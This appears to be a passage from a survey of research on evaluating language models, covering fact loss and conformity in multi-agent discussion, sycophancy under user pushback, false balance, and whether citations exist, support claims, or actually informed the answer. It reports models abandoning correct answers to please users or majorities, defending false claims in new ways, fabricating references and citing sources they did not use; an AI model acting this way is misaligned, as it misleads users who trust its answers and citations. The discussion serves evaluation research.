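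Wan and colleagues used 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 issues from the news. After three rounds, the share of critical facts missing from all the agents' messages ranged from 22% for Qwen 3.5 on the dilemmas to 73% for GPT-4.1 on the news. Stance entropy, which they report for GPT-4.1, also fell. Most of the loss came from agents reading each other's messages. On the news issues, GPT-4.1 lost 68% of the critical facts when every agent read every message, but only 19% when the agents wrote for three rounds without reading each other's messages.

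Wan and colleagues also report fact survival for individual agents, with even larger losses, but these figures are less reliable than those for whole groups because an agent's score can fall even when it has lost nothing. For example, if an agent starts with four facts, keeps them all and learns four more from the others, its score falls to 0.5.

GPT-5 judged that the omissions left a misleading picture of 65% of the dilemmas and 58% of the news issues. Another test used less controversial dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. Groups got 19% of them wrong. A few of those errors may be ordinary variation, because the test included only cases the single model had already got right.

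Telling the agents to be stubborn kept their positions apart but hardly helped preserve the facts. Mixing GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 preserved 60% of the critical facts on the news issues, compared with 36% for a mix of three GPT models. Wan and colleagues conclude that variety among models slows the loss of facts. However, groups of only Gemini 3 or only Qwen 3.5 preserved more than 60%, so the advantage may come from replacing weak GPT models rather than from variety.

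### When discussion beats voting

A vote among independent answers can't help if most of them are wrong. A discussion can, provided that the agents with the right answer say so and persuade the others. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, describe this with three rates:

- c, the withholding rate, is how often an agent that privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
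- a, the internalization rate, is how often such an agent also adopts that answer in private.
- γ, the net correction rate, is how often agents that meet disagreement switch from wrong to right, minus how often they switch from right to wrong.

Suppose nearly all the agents are wrong. In each round, the small group that is right loses a share ca of its members to the majority and gains (1 − c)γ by speaking up, so its size is multiplied by

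1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

This is greater than 1, and the group grows, only if c is below the critical rate

c* = γ / (γ + a)

With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the critical withholding rate is 55%. The correct minority grows by 16% a round if agents withhold 40% of the time, and shrinks by 17% a round if they withhold 70% of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues tested nine models on a hiring decision designed to mislead the initial majority. All five agents read a briefing with three points in favor of the weaker candidate and one in favor of the stronger. Most agents also have private notes with two points for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so they see the weaker candidate leading 4–3. Up to three agents have notes with four points for the stronger candidate and see that candidate leading 5–4. All the notes together clearly favor the stronger candidate. In each of three rounds, an agent states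 a recommendation and may reveal one note. It is also asked separately for its private choice and told that nobody will see the reply.

The further withholding rose above the critical rate, the less a group's discussion improved on its initial vote. The same pattern appeared on two of three other benchmarks. When the researchers replaced every public answer with the majority's, the gain from discussion almost disappeared. Replacing public answers with private ones helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models in that experiment already gave the same answer in public and in private. Switching off step-by-step reasoning increased the gain in all six models they compared. With reasoning on, agents adopted the majority's answer more readily and mostly shared evidence for their own choice.

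The study's count of "withholding" includes agents that agree with the majority because new evidence changed their minds, so the name is partly misleading. In the reasoning models, the private answer had usually changed too, and the evidence shared so far usually favored the majority. The formula predicts too few recoveries from a wrong majority, because it ignores the effect of a decisive private note reaching the group. The study is good evidence that silencing dissent removes the benefit of discussion, but the critical rate is only a rough guide to when that will happen.

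### Agreeing while still computing the other answer

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked inside models that gave in to other agents' wrong answers. They used questions with an intermediate step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. To answer "Madrid", a model has to work out "Spain", which nobody in the conversation mentions. The model first answers alone. Three scripted agents then give the same wrong answer, such as "Rome", and the model answers again.

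At that moment, a method called the Jacobian lens uses the model's internal activations to rank the tokens the model is close to producing. The premise score below is how often the original intermediate step ranks in the top 100, minus how often an unrelated entity does. The score covers only cases where the model gave in.

| | Gave in | Premise score | Gave in, own first answer hidden | Premise score, own first answer hidden |
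|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

All four models still computed the premise of the right answer in some of these cases, even when they could not see their own earlier reply. Whether a model could see that reply also strongly affected how often it gave in, so a system's designers can change the amount of agreement by showing or hiding it, without adding any evidence.

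A premise score doesn't show that a model "believes" the original answer. Ni and Zou strengthened the premise's internal signal to test whether it could still affect the output. This restored the original answer in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened the signal for an unrelated entity. It had no effect in Gemma or Llama. The results come mostly from questions about birthplaces and universities, because three of the four models always kept their original answers on capitals.

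In free debates among copies of each model, counting these internal signals as votes in the first round was no more accurate than counting the stated answers. The lens also needs access to a model's activations, so customers of closed models can't use it. The practical lesson is to save each agent's independent first answer and show it next to the final one.

### Designing a system to keep disagreement

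Using different models is one way to stop a group from converging, although models from different companies can share errors. Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, ran 120 simulated policy discussions about child welfare and housing. Seven evaluators, each with an assigned priority such as security or simplicity, read a debate and ranked three options. In some runs, all seven used the same small model, and in others each used a different one. If the most popular option gets M of N first-choice votes and there are K options, then

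concentration = (M − N/K) / (N − N/K)

The published formula rounds N/K down, but the paper's results match the version without rounding. Without rounding, if five of seven votes go to one of three options, the concentration is 57%.

Using seven models reduced average concentration from 71% to 46% on child welfare and from 46% to 23% on housing. The largest group shrank from 5.6 votes to 4.5 on child welfare and from 4.5 to 3.4 on housing. However, three of the evaluators all prioritized security but behaved differently because they used different models, so some of the extra disagreement reflects the choice of model rather than a clash of values.

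Sela had Claude Sonnet 4 rate how well each evaluator's reasoning fit its assigned priority, then weighted the votes by these ratings. This lowered concentration to 41% on child welfare but raised it to 27% on housing, where the two priorities with the highest ratings mostly favored deregulation. Weighting votes this way can thus reduce the variety of views. Sela recommends reporting both the weighted and unweighted results, which lets readers see the difference.

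A system that preserves disagreement also needs a way to handle it. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) sorts cases by whether agents give similar reasons and whether they reach the same decision. Five agents with different priorities decided whether to remove each of 600 online posts, and the researchers compared the results with the level of disagreement among human labelers, measured from 0 to 1.

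| Reasons | Decisions | Suggested response | Posts | Human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Same | Decide automatically | 24 | 0.64 |
| Different | Same | Decide, but keep the different explanations | 118 | 0.35 |
| Different | Different | Look for more context | 382 | 0.75 |
| Similar | Different | Send to a person | 76 | 0.78 |

The idea behind the last row is that agents that describe a post in the same way but reach different decisions probably weigh values differently, a difference that more context won't resolve. The data support this only weakly, because human disagreement was almost the same in the last two rows and nobody checked whether the posts in the last row involved a conflict of values. The first row is more worrying because the scheme would decide those posts automatically, even though people disagreed considerably about them.

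### Correcting a user who is wrong

If a user asks why Napoleon was so short, a good reply says that he was about average height. The simplest measure is the percentage of false-premise questions for which the reply says the premise is false. The test should also include questions with true premises, or a model that objects to everything would get a perfect score.

Testing whether a model resists pushback requires a second message from the user. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and the user replies "I think that's wrong" to every answer without giving a reason. If the model then abandons 20 of its right answers and corrects 5 of its wrong ones, its accuracy falls to 65%. It has abandoned 25% of its right answers, and this share measures how easily it gives in. A model that never changed an answer would get the best possible score, zero, but it would also keep its wrong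 answers when the user had proof, so some of the objections in the test should contain good evidence.

Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, offer a way to calculate how far an argument should move an agent. Their software rates the strength of each argument from 0 to 1 and computes

L = Σ ± ln(1 + strength × weight)

stance = 2 / (1 + e^(−L)) − 1

where supporting arguments count as positive and opposing ones as negative. With all weights set to 1, one supporting argument of strength 0.8 gives a stance of 0.29, and an objection of strength 0.5 lowers it to 0.09. Counting the same objection three times would lower it to −0.30, but the software merges near-duplicates, so repetition alone should change nothing. A tester could compare a model's actual shift with this figure. The strengths and weights are modeling choices, though, so the figure is a benchmark for consistency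 and not the correct amount of persuasion.

Small models may respond to counterarguments in an all-or-nothing way. When Sela showed counterarguments to models with about 8 billion parameters, the models either kept their position completely or gave it up completely.

In *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?*, Arman (2026) tested whether groups of agents would accept a correction. Five agents discussed a false claim, such as that eating only lemons can cure cancer, as if it were true. After four turns, they received an authoritative correction. In some runs, the software also told each agent to find a flaw in the consensus when their replies became too similar. Arman counted a group as recovered if its replies contained at least two expected keywords and an automatic judge found that it had accepted the correction.

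| | No intervention | Required dissent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.9% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.1% | 26.1% |

Requiring dissent made the replies more varied in both models, but only GPT-4o-mini recovered more often. In a sample of replies written just after the instruction, 94% of Gemini's kept the false claim and defended it in a new way, compared with 24% of GPT-4o-mini's. Arman proposes reporting this percentage, the premise-preservation rate, along with the average change in position on a scale from −3 (endorsing the false claim) to +3 (rejecting it).

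Giving GPT-4o-mini's agents permanent roles, including a skeptic, lowered recovery to 35.8%, so the form of the dissent matters too. GPT-4o-mini also judged the replies and may have favored its own. Because the agents received a correction from an authority, the experiment doesn't show whether either model would correct a user who insisted on the false claim. Ni and Zou cite earlier studies in which models agreed with users against their own knowledge and changed factual answers under repeated persuasion.

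### The problem of false balance

A measure that rewards dissent could encourage models to present settled questions as open. Arman found that instructing Gemini's agents to disagree led them to invent new defenses of false claims, which a score based only on variety would have counted as an improvement.

One option is to measure whether views appear in proportion to their support among specialists. Suppose 97% of specialists accept a finding and 3% reject it. A reply that gives both sides equal weight has an entropy of 0.69, the highest possible for two views, so scoring by entropy favors false balance. Measuring the distance between the reply's split and the specialists' split penalizes false balance heavily, with a distance of 0.47, but a reply that reports only the majority view has a distance of just 0.03. Because this penalty for leaving out a small minority is so slight, a tester who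 cares about minority views that may turn out to be right has to check for them separately.

Another reply is to reward dissent only on contested questions, as Radharapu and colleagues try to do. But the 70% rule measures how popular an answer is, not how well the evidence supports it, and they could apply it only where they had human answers. One of their question sets without human answers asks whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures. Many people would say yes, but that doesn't make the historical evidence evenly balanced, so a model that calls the question debatable hasn't necessarily given the better answer.

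The objection is strongest where factual and value questions share one score. The reference for a factual question should be the evidence or the views of people who have studied it, while the reference for a value question should be the views of the people the decision affects. Many questions contain both. A reply about rent control can state firmly what studies have found about its effects on construction, if they agree, and also report that people differ on how to weigh the interests of current tenants against those of future ones. Scoring the two parts separately prevents a fair summary of the values from offsetting a false statement about construction. Someone still has to decide which questions count as settled, and a tester should publish the list so that others can challenge it.

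## Whether cited sources support the claims

Readers can check an answer that cites its sources. Many chatbots now link their sentences to sources, and research agents search the web and write long reports with many citations. A citation helps only if the source exists and supports the claim next to it. A source can meet both conditions even if the model didn't rely on it to write the answer.

### The "according to" test

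*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a standard for support called Attributable to Identified Sources. A source supports a claim if an ordinary reader would agree with a sentence that starts "According to this source" and continues with the claim. In the paper's example, a chatbot writes that George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out. It cites a paragraph that gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month of the album's release, November 1968. The paragraph supports the claim because a reader can work out his age from the dates, even though the paragraph doesn't mention it.

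The claim has to make sense on its own before anyone can test it, so "he was 25 years old" needs a name and an event. The test also allows some reasoning and background knowledge, which makes borderline cases hard to judge. In another of the paper's examples, a source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the claim is that the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a reader has to know that those three films make up the trilogy.

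A false claim passes this test if the source contains the same error. Any claim that the cited page doesn't contain fails, even if it is true. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left the quality of the source to other measures.

### Citation recall and citation precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that automates the test of whether cited sources support a claim. Models answered questions using 100-word passages and could cite up to three per sentence. An entailment model then checked whether the cited passages, joined together, implied the sentence.

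Citation recall is the share of sentences that are fully supported by their cited passages, counting uncited sentences as unsupported. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute support. A citation doesn't count as contributing if the cited passages together don't fully support the sentence, or if its passage can't support the sentence alone and the other cited passages can do so without it.

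Here is an invented paragraph of four sentences about a bridge, with five cited pages:

| Sentence | What the cited pages contain | Supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Alder Bridge opened in 1931. | A: the opening date | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It carries 20,000 vehicles a day and got new paint in 2019. | B: the traffic figure; C: the repainting; D: a different bridge | Yes | 2 of 3 |
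| It is the longest bridge in the county. | E: "the longest road bridge in the county" | No | 0 of 1 |
| Floods closed it for a week in 2022. | No citation | No | – |

The pages support two of the four sentences, so citation recall is 50%. Three of the five citations count, so citation precision is 60%.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the precision formula. If page B gave both the traffic figure and the date of the repainting, page C would no longer count as a correct citation, even though it confirms one of the two facts. The automatic verdicts agreed with human ones 85.1% of the time for recall but only 77.6% for precision. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same GPT-3.5 Turbo outputs at 39.5% precision with ALCE's formula and 72.3% with a revised one, so precision figures from papers that use different formulas are not comparable.

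On ambiguous factual questions, the 2023 version of ChatGPT had a citation recall of 73.6% and a precision of 72.5%. When it answered from memory and software attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, both fell to 26.7%, although the answers were nearly as accurate. A model can get almost perfect citation scores by copying a passage and citing it, so ALCE also measures fluency and correctness.

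People had already graded commercial search tools in a similar way for *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), which reported an average citation precision of 74.5%.

### Following the links in research reports

ALCE gives every model a fixed collection of passages, whereas a research agent can cite any page on the web. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents in four steps:

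1. The agent searches the web and writes a report with citations.
2. An ordinary program, with no language model involved, splits the report into sentences and pairs each one with its citations. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program also attaches it to all the preceding sentences that have none.
3. The software tries to fetch every cited page.
4. It gives each pair three pass-or-fail tests: whether the link works, whether the page is on the same topic as the sentence, and whether the page supports the facts in the sentence.

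An automatic judge carries out the last two tests. A pair fails the support test if the page contradicts the facts, doesn't contain them, or leaves the judge uncertain. The table shows eight of the 14 models.

| Share of pairs that passed | Link works | On topic | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
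| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For all 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on topic, but only 39–77% of the pairs passed the support test. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim. The three open-weight models produced a cited report for only 17–40% of the queries.

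The paper reports using 130 queries, but the main results probably cover fewer. Every model's success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, such as 83.3% or 96.7%, and 130 queries can't produce those figures.

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as web searches, that two of the models could make:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: pairs supported | Claude Opus 4.6: pairs supported |
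|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At every setting, at least 92% of the links worked and at least 92% of the pages were on topic. Onweller and colleagues conclude that too much information makes the models worse at matching facts to sources.

### Other reasons for the low scores

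Some of the failures may come from the test itself, because a judge that sees only part of a page can miss the sentence that supports a claim. The topic judge saw 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. The paper states no limit for the support judge. If it had the same limit, long documents would fail more often than they should, and an agent that searches more might cite more long documents.

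Paywalled and blocked pages count as broken links. They can't explain most of the failures, because nearly all of GPT-5.4's links worked, yet fewer than half of its pairs passed the support test. But a page that shows only the first paragraphs of a news article could pass the link test and then fail the support test.

The rule for attaching citations could matter much more. Suppose a paragraph has five sentences and ends with one citation, which the writer meant only for the last sentence. The program pairs the citation with all five sentences. If the page supports only the last one, the score is 20%, even though the citation is accurate. Reports with longer paragraphs and fewer citations would therefore score worse, and an agent's reports may change in this way when it searches more. The low score is partly fair, because a reader can't tell which sentences the citation covers either.

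Judging each page separately also lowers the score when a sentence combines facts from two pages. In the bridge example, pages B and C together support the second sentence, but neither does alone. A strict judge would pass only the sentence-page pair that includes page A, so the paragraph would score 20% on this test. Under ALCE, it has a citation recall of 50% and a precision of 60%.

Onweller and colleagues didn't test any of these effects. They calibrated the support judge by reviewing 50–100 of its verdicts by hand, but published no error rate. They also don't give the number of pairs behind each figure in the search experiment. GPT-5.4's 78.6% could be 11 pairs out of 14, and Claude's 80% could be four out of five. With samples that small, Claude's fall of 22 points could be chance. GPT-5.4's fall of 62 points is too large to be chance, unless a few bad reports supplied most of the pairs.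 The study is good evidence that citations often support claims less well than they appear to, but the reported support rates may be too low, and it is unclear how much of the decline comes from searching more.

If the decline is real, it may be because an agent with more search results reads less of each. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) varied the length of the source excerpts given to a small model as it wrote about 63 research questions. When the excerpts grew from 400 to 1,500 characters, the share of cited claims that the source supported rose from 45% to 58%. Most of the gain came from the first 400 extra characters. Larger models may behave differently, and Onweller and colleagues didn't measure how much of each page their agents read.

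### What journalists and doctors found

Human graders have also found many unsupported citations. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters graded 2,709 answers to news questions in 14 languages. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025.

The journalists found a significant sourcing problem in 31% of the answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 18%. Gemini gave no direct link to a source in 42% of its answers. It also often attributed claims to a broadcaster without linking to it. The prompts may have encouraged this, because they asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's material where possible.

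In individual cases, citations failed in several ways. ChatGPT gave detailed figures on China's exports, but a Swiss journalist couldn't find many of them in either of the cited sources. When someone asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine articles by the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three, and one of the others was about a mumps outbreak. Perplexity also found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, but concluded that, according to the site, he hadn't.

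These percentages aren't comparable with those of Onweller and colleagues, because the journalists graded whole answers and the 31% includes only serious problems. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work.

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses software called SourceCheckup to test whether cited sources support medical answers. The test covered 800 questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. In the 2024 preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, SourceCheckup agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of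 the time.

Figures for whole responses look worse than figures for statements because a single failure is enough. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, propose a compromise, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the evidence supports each claim:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

If nine claims score 0.95 for support and one scores 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.86 and the geometric mean is 0.60. One claim with no support brings the geometric mean to zero. This makes serious failures harder to hide, but an unsupported trivial claim, or a mistake by the judge, can lower the score as much as a false drug dose.

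Scientists also misreport their sources. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), which describes software for checking manuscripts, cites a 2017 review of 15 studies that put the rate of such errors in scientific papers at 14.5%. In most of these cases, the source did not support the statement, contradicted it or was unrelated to it. The 30% rate for GPT-4o is about twice as high, although the methods differ.

### References that don't exist

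Some citations fail because the source does not exist. In the EBU and BBC study, three broadcasters received convincing links to pages that had never existed, including some on the broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had deleted articles on controversial subjects. The problem can be much more common in academic writing. *sciwrite-lint* cites a 2026 test of 13 models in which the share of invented references ranged from 14% for DeepSeek to 95% for Hunyuan.

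Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, built a benchmark for software that detects fake references. It contains 6,475 real references and 2,967 fake ones. They made 2,500 of the fakes by altering real references, for example by replacing a technical term in the title, adding an author who doesn't exist or changing the year. They collected the other 467 from papers and public records.

A reference passes only if the software finds a matching record and the title, authors, identifier, venue and year all agree with it, with some tolerance for cases such as preprints. "Fake" references therefore include real papers cited with a wrong detail, even though a reader could often still find the paper. *MuninAI* (2026) mentions a study of 931 papers in which models got the DOI, a paper's permanent identifier, wrong more often than any other detail.

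Shi and colleagues compared their system with general models and GPTZero, a commercial detector. The first two columns below cover the altered references and the real ones tested alongside them, and the last two cover the naturally occurring set.

| | Altered fakes caught | Real references wrongly flagged | Natural fakes caught | Real references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
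| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |
| CiteAudit | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |

Shi and colleagues argue that the altered fakes resemble natural ones, because GPTZero caught 72% of both. That comparison leaves out the real references, and most of the tools' results on those differed greatly between the two sets. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the first set but 1,379 of the 2,889 in the second. One possible reason is that the first set uses clean library records, while the second includes the messier formatting of actual papers. Results on the second set are the better guide to practical use.

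Even CiteAudit's 5% error rate would be far too high for routine screening, because fake references are rare. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports an audit in *The Lancet* that verified 97.1 million references from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 that were likely fake, or one in 24,000. The rate rose 12-fold from 2023 through 2025. At CiteAudit's error rate, checking all 97.1 million would flag about five million real references. The tool is more useful for a reference list that already looks suspicious.

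Another audit, which *MuninAI* also mentions, estimates that preprints and journals contained about 146,000 invented citations in 2025. The two audits cover different literature, so neither gives a rate for science as a whole.

### Judging the source

A real source that supports the claim may still be a poor one. In the EBU and BBC study, Perplexity based part of an answer about why people hate Tesla on a satirical column, without saying it was satire. The claim would probably pass the support test. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, adds a test of whether the source is adequate for what the user intends to do. For a medical study, adequacy depends on its design, its age, the patients it covered and the institution behind it.

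Grades for the answer itself don't reliably reveal problems with its sources. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) compared web-based answers with and without sources that reviewers had flagged as untrustworthy. Answers with flagged sources were no worse in fluency, relevance or scope. Only the reviewers' overall judgment of whether an answer was fit to publish partly reflected the problem. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, doctors' satisfaction with answers to complex medical questions didn't correlate with citation quality.

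Some studies measure source quality by rating whole websites. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) used fact-checking databases and media ratings to measure how much chatbots relied on credible and non-credible sources. It then measured support separately for each group, so a claim supported only by an unreliable site doesn't get the same credit as one supported by a reliable site. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compared the sites that Google's AI summaries cite with the ordinary results on the same page. The cited sites had higher credibility scores on average, though the comparison leaves out sites without a score.

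Rating whole websites takes little work, but it misses differences between pages on the same site. Radio France is a reputable broadcaster, yet Gemini used material from one of the broadcaster's satirical programs to answer a question about Musk's salute. In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead rated each cited page on eight measures, including relevance, factual accuracy, objectivity, freshness and accountability. They used an automatic judge, calibrated against human labels, to rate 3,996 sources for 100 queries.

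Experts can agree on how reliable a reference is, at least in medicine. In *ChatGPT Versus DeepSeek for Breast Cancer Information Retrieval*, experts rated the reliability of 313 references. Their agreement was 0.84 for ChatGPT's references and 0.94 for DeepSeek's, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two models' own ratings agreed less with the experts' majority view, at 0.60 to 0.80.

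Retractions need a separate check, because a retracted paper can still look reputable and support the claim. *sciwrite-lint* recommends comparing every cited DOI with the Retraction Watch database, which has more than 60,000 entries.

### Copied sources and missing ones

Rating pages one at a time can't show whether several repeat the same original source. Part of Gemini's answer about Musk relied on a Wikipedia page that attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled *Le Monde* article. Listing all three as sources would make the evidence look stronger than it was.

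A tester could trace each citation to its origin and compute the effective number of origins, using the same formula as for the effective number of ideas. Suppose an answer cites five articles, of which four repeat one news agency's story and the fifth reports a separate interview. The effective number is 1.65, so the five citations count as fewer than two independent sources. Tracing is the difficult part, because many articles don't credit the report they copied.

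An answer can also be misleading because of the sources it leaves out. When the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and the Russian embassy in Ireland. RTBF's journalist objected that these sources don't mention the two constitutional changes that allowed him to stay in office. Across the study, journalists found a significant lack of context in 14% of answers.

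Measuring omissions requires a list of sources that a good answer should cite. Chaganti took each research question from a published paper and used that paper's reference list, which averaged 17.7 entries. With the longest excerpts, sources supported 58% of the small model's cited claims, but the model cited only 40% of the expected papers. Longer excerpts hardly changed this share, but giving the model the expected papers directly raised it to 60%. Chaganti calls the share "citation recall", a term ALCE uses for a different measure. It is only a rough measure of omissions, because another expert might have chosen different papers.

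For a disputed question, the list should include the main sources on each side, and the tester should report the share cited from each. An answer could have perfect citation recall and precision under ALCE even if it cited eight of the ten studies in favor of a drug and none of the five that found no benefit.

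## Whether a claim came from the source it names

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller an adult can take in a day. The model writes "4 grams" because it learned that figure in training. It then finds the same figure in the drug's leaflet, which is among its search results, and cites the leaflet. The leaflet fully supports the answer, but the model did not get the answer from it. The patient would have seen the same text if the model had taken the figure from the leaflet.

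*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which identifies sources that caused the model to write it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model is given retrieved documents to answer from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the source both supports the statement and caused the model to write it. The paper uses the term "post-rationalization" for answering from memory and then looking for a source that fits.

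A patient who opens the leaflet to confirm the figure loses nothing if the citation is unfaithful. Faithfulness matters to people who trust the citation without opening it, or who expect the system's answers to change when its sources do. If the manufacturer lowers the limit to 3 grams, a model that relies on the leaflet will give the new figure, while one that answers from memory may keep giving 4 grams and citing the leaflet. A hospital that had tested the system on the old leaflet would have found perfect support and no sign of this problem. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes the same problem in law, where a model can cite a real, accurate authority that its verdict doesn't depend on.

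### Removing the source

The simplest test is to delete a source and see whether the answer changes. But if two sources state the same fact, deleting either one may change nothing, even though the model relied on them. ContextCite avoids this problem by deleting many random combinations. It splits the supplied text into sentences, deletes about half of them at random, and computes the probability p that the model would still write the original statement. After repeating this, it fits the formula

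log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's influence score. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

Suppose sentences A and B both state the fact, and either is enough for the model:

| Sentences present | Probability of the statement | log(p / (1 − p)) |
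|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| A only | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| B only | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Neither | 0.05 | −2.94 |

Deleting only A or only B from the full text changes nothing, so both would score zero. But across all four combinations, adding A raises the last column by 2.94 on average, and so does adding B. An ordinary linear fit therefore gives each sentence a weight of 2.94.

In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method with two small models on question answering and news summaries. With 32 deletions, it generally found the sentences that mattered most as well as, or better than, deleting one sentence at a time. When they hid malicious instructions in the text, the method ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for single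 deletions by having a smaller model discard unpromising sources first.

Neither method can show whether the "4 grams" in the painkiller example came from the leaflet. A model that has memorized the figure can write it again without the leaflet, whether or not it used the leaflet the first time.

### Changing the source

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) change a fact in the source instead of deleting it. They give a model a question and five retrieved passages, and look for a date or other number that appears in both the answer and the passages. They replace it with a false number throughout the passages and ask again. If the model repeats the false number, it used the passages, and if it gives the original, it answered from memory.

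When altered passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, Qwen2.5 7B still answered 1037 and cited two of those passages. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the same model wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967, which is absurd but did come from the cited source.

Across six open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers came from memory. Within the Qwen family, the smallest model had the lowest rate and the largest had the highest, at 13.3%. The four larger models cited a source for 89–100% of their answers from memory, about as often as for their other answers, so readers can't tell the two apart by looking for a citation.

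The rate also depends on how far the researchers move the date:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model may rely on a passage when its date is plausible and answer from memory when the date looks wrong, which is often sensible. Small changes to the date therefore give a better estimate. Every copy of the date also has to change. Abbas and colleagues did not at first change the passages' titles, so models could still read some of the true dates in them. Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5 7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

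In about a quarter of all cases, the 14-billion-parameter model gave the number from the altered passages with a warning that the source might be wrong, which is more useful than just choosing between the two numbers. It did this, for example, when the passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029. Abbas and colleagues count these responses as using the source.

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether software can detect, without changing the source, that an answer came from memory. Using entailment models to check whether the source supported the answer gave an average AUROC of 0.51. They conclude that support checks can't detect this problem even in principle. That is true of the painkiller example, where the leaflet does support the answer. But their experiment doesn't show it, because the altered passages no longer contained the numbers that the models gave from memory. A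 good support check should have detected the mismatch, so the result mainly shows that these entailment models were weak.

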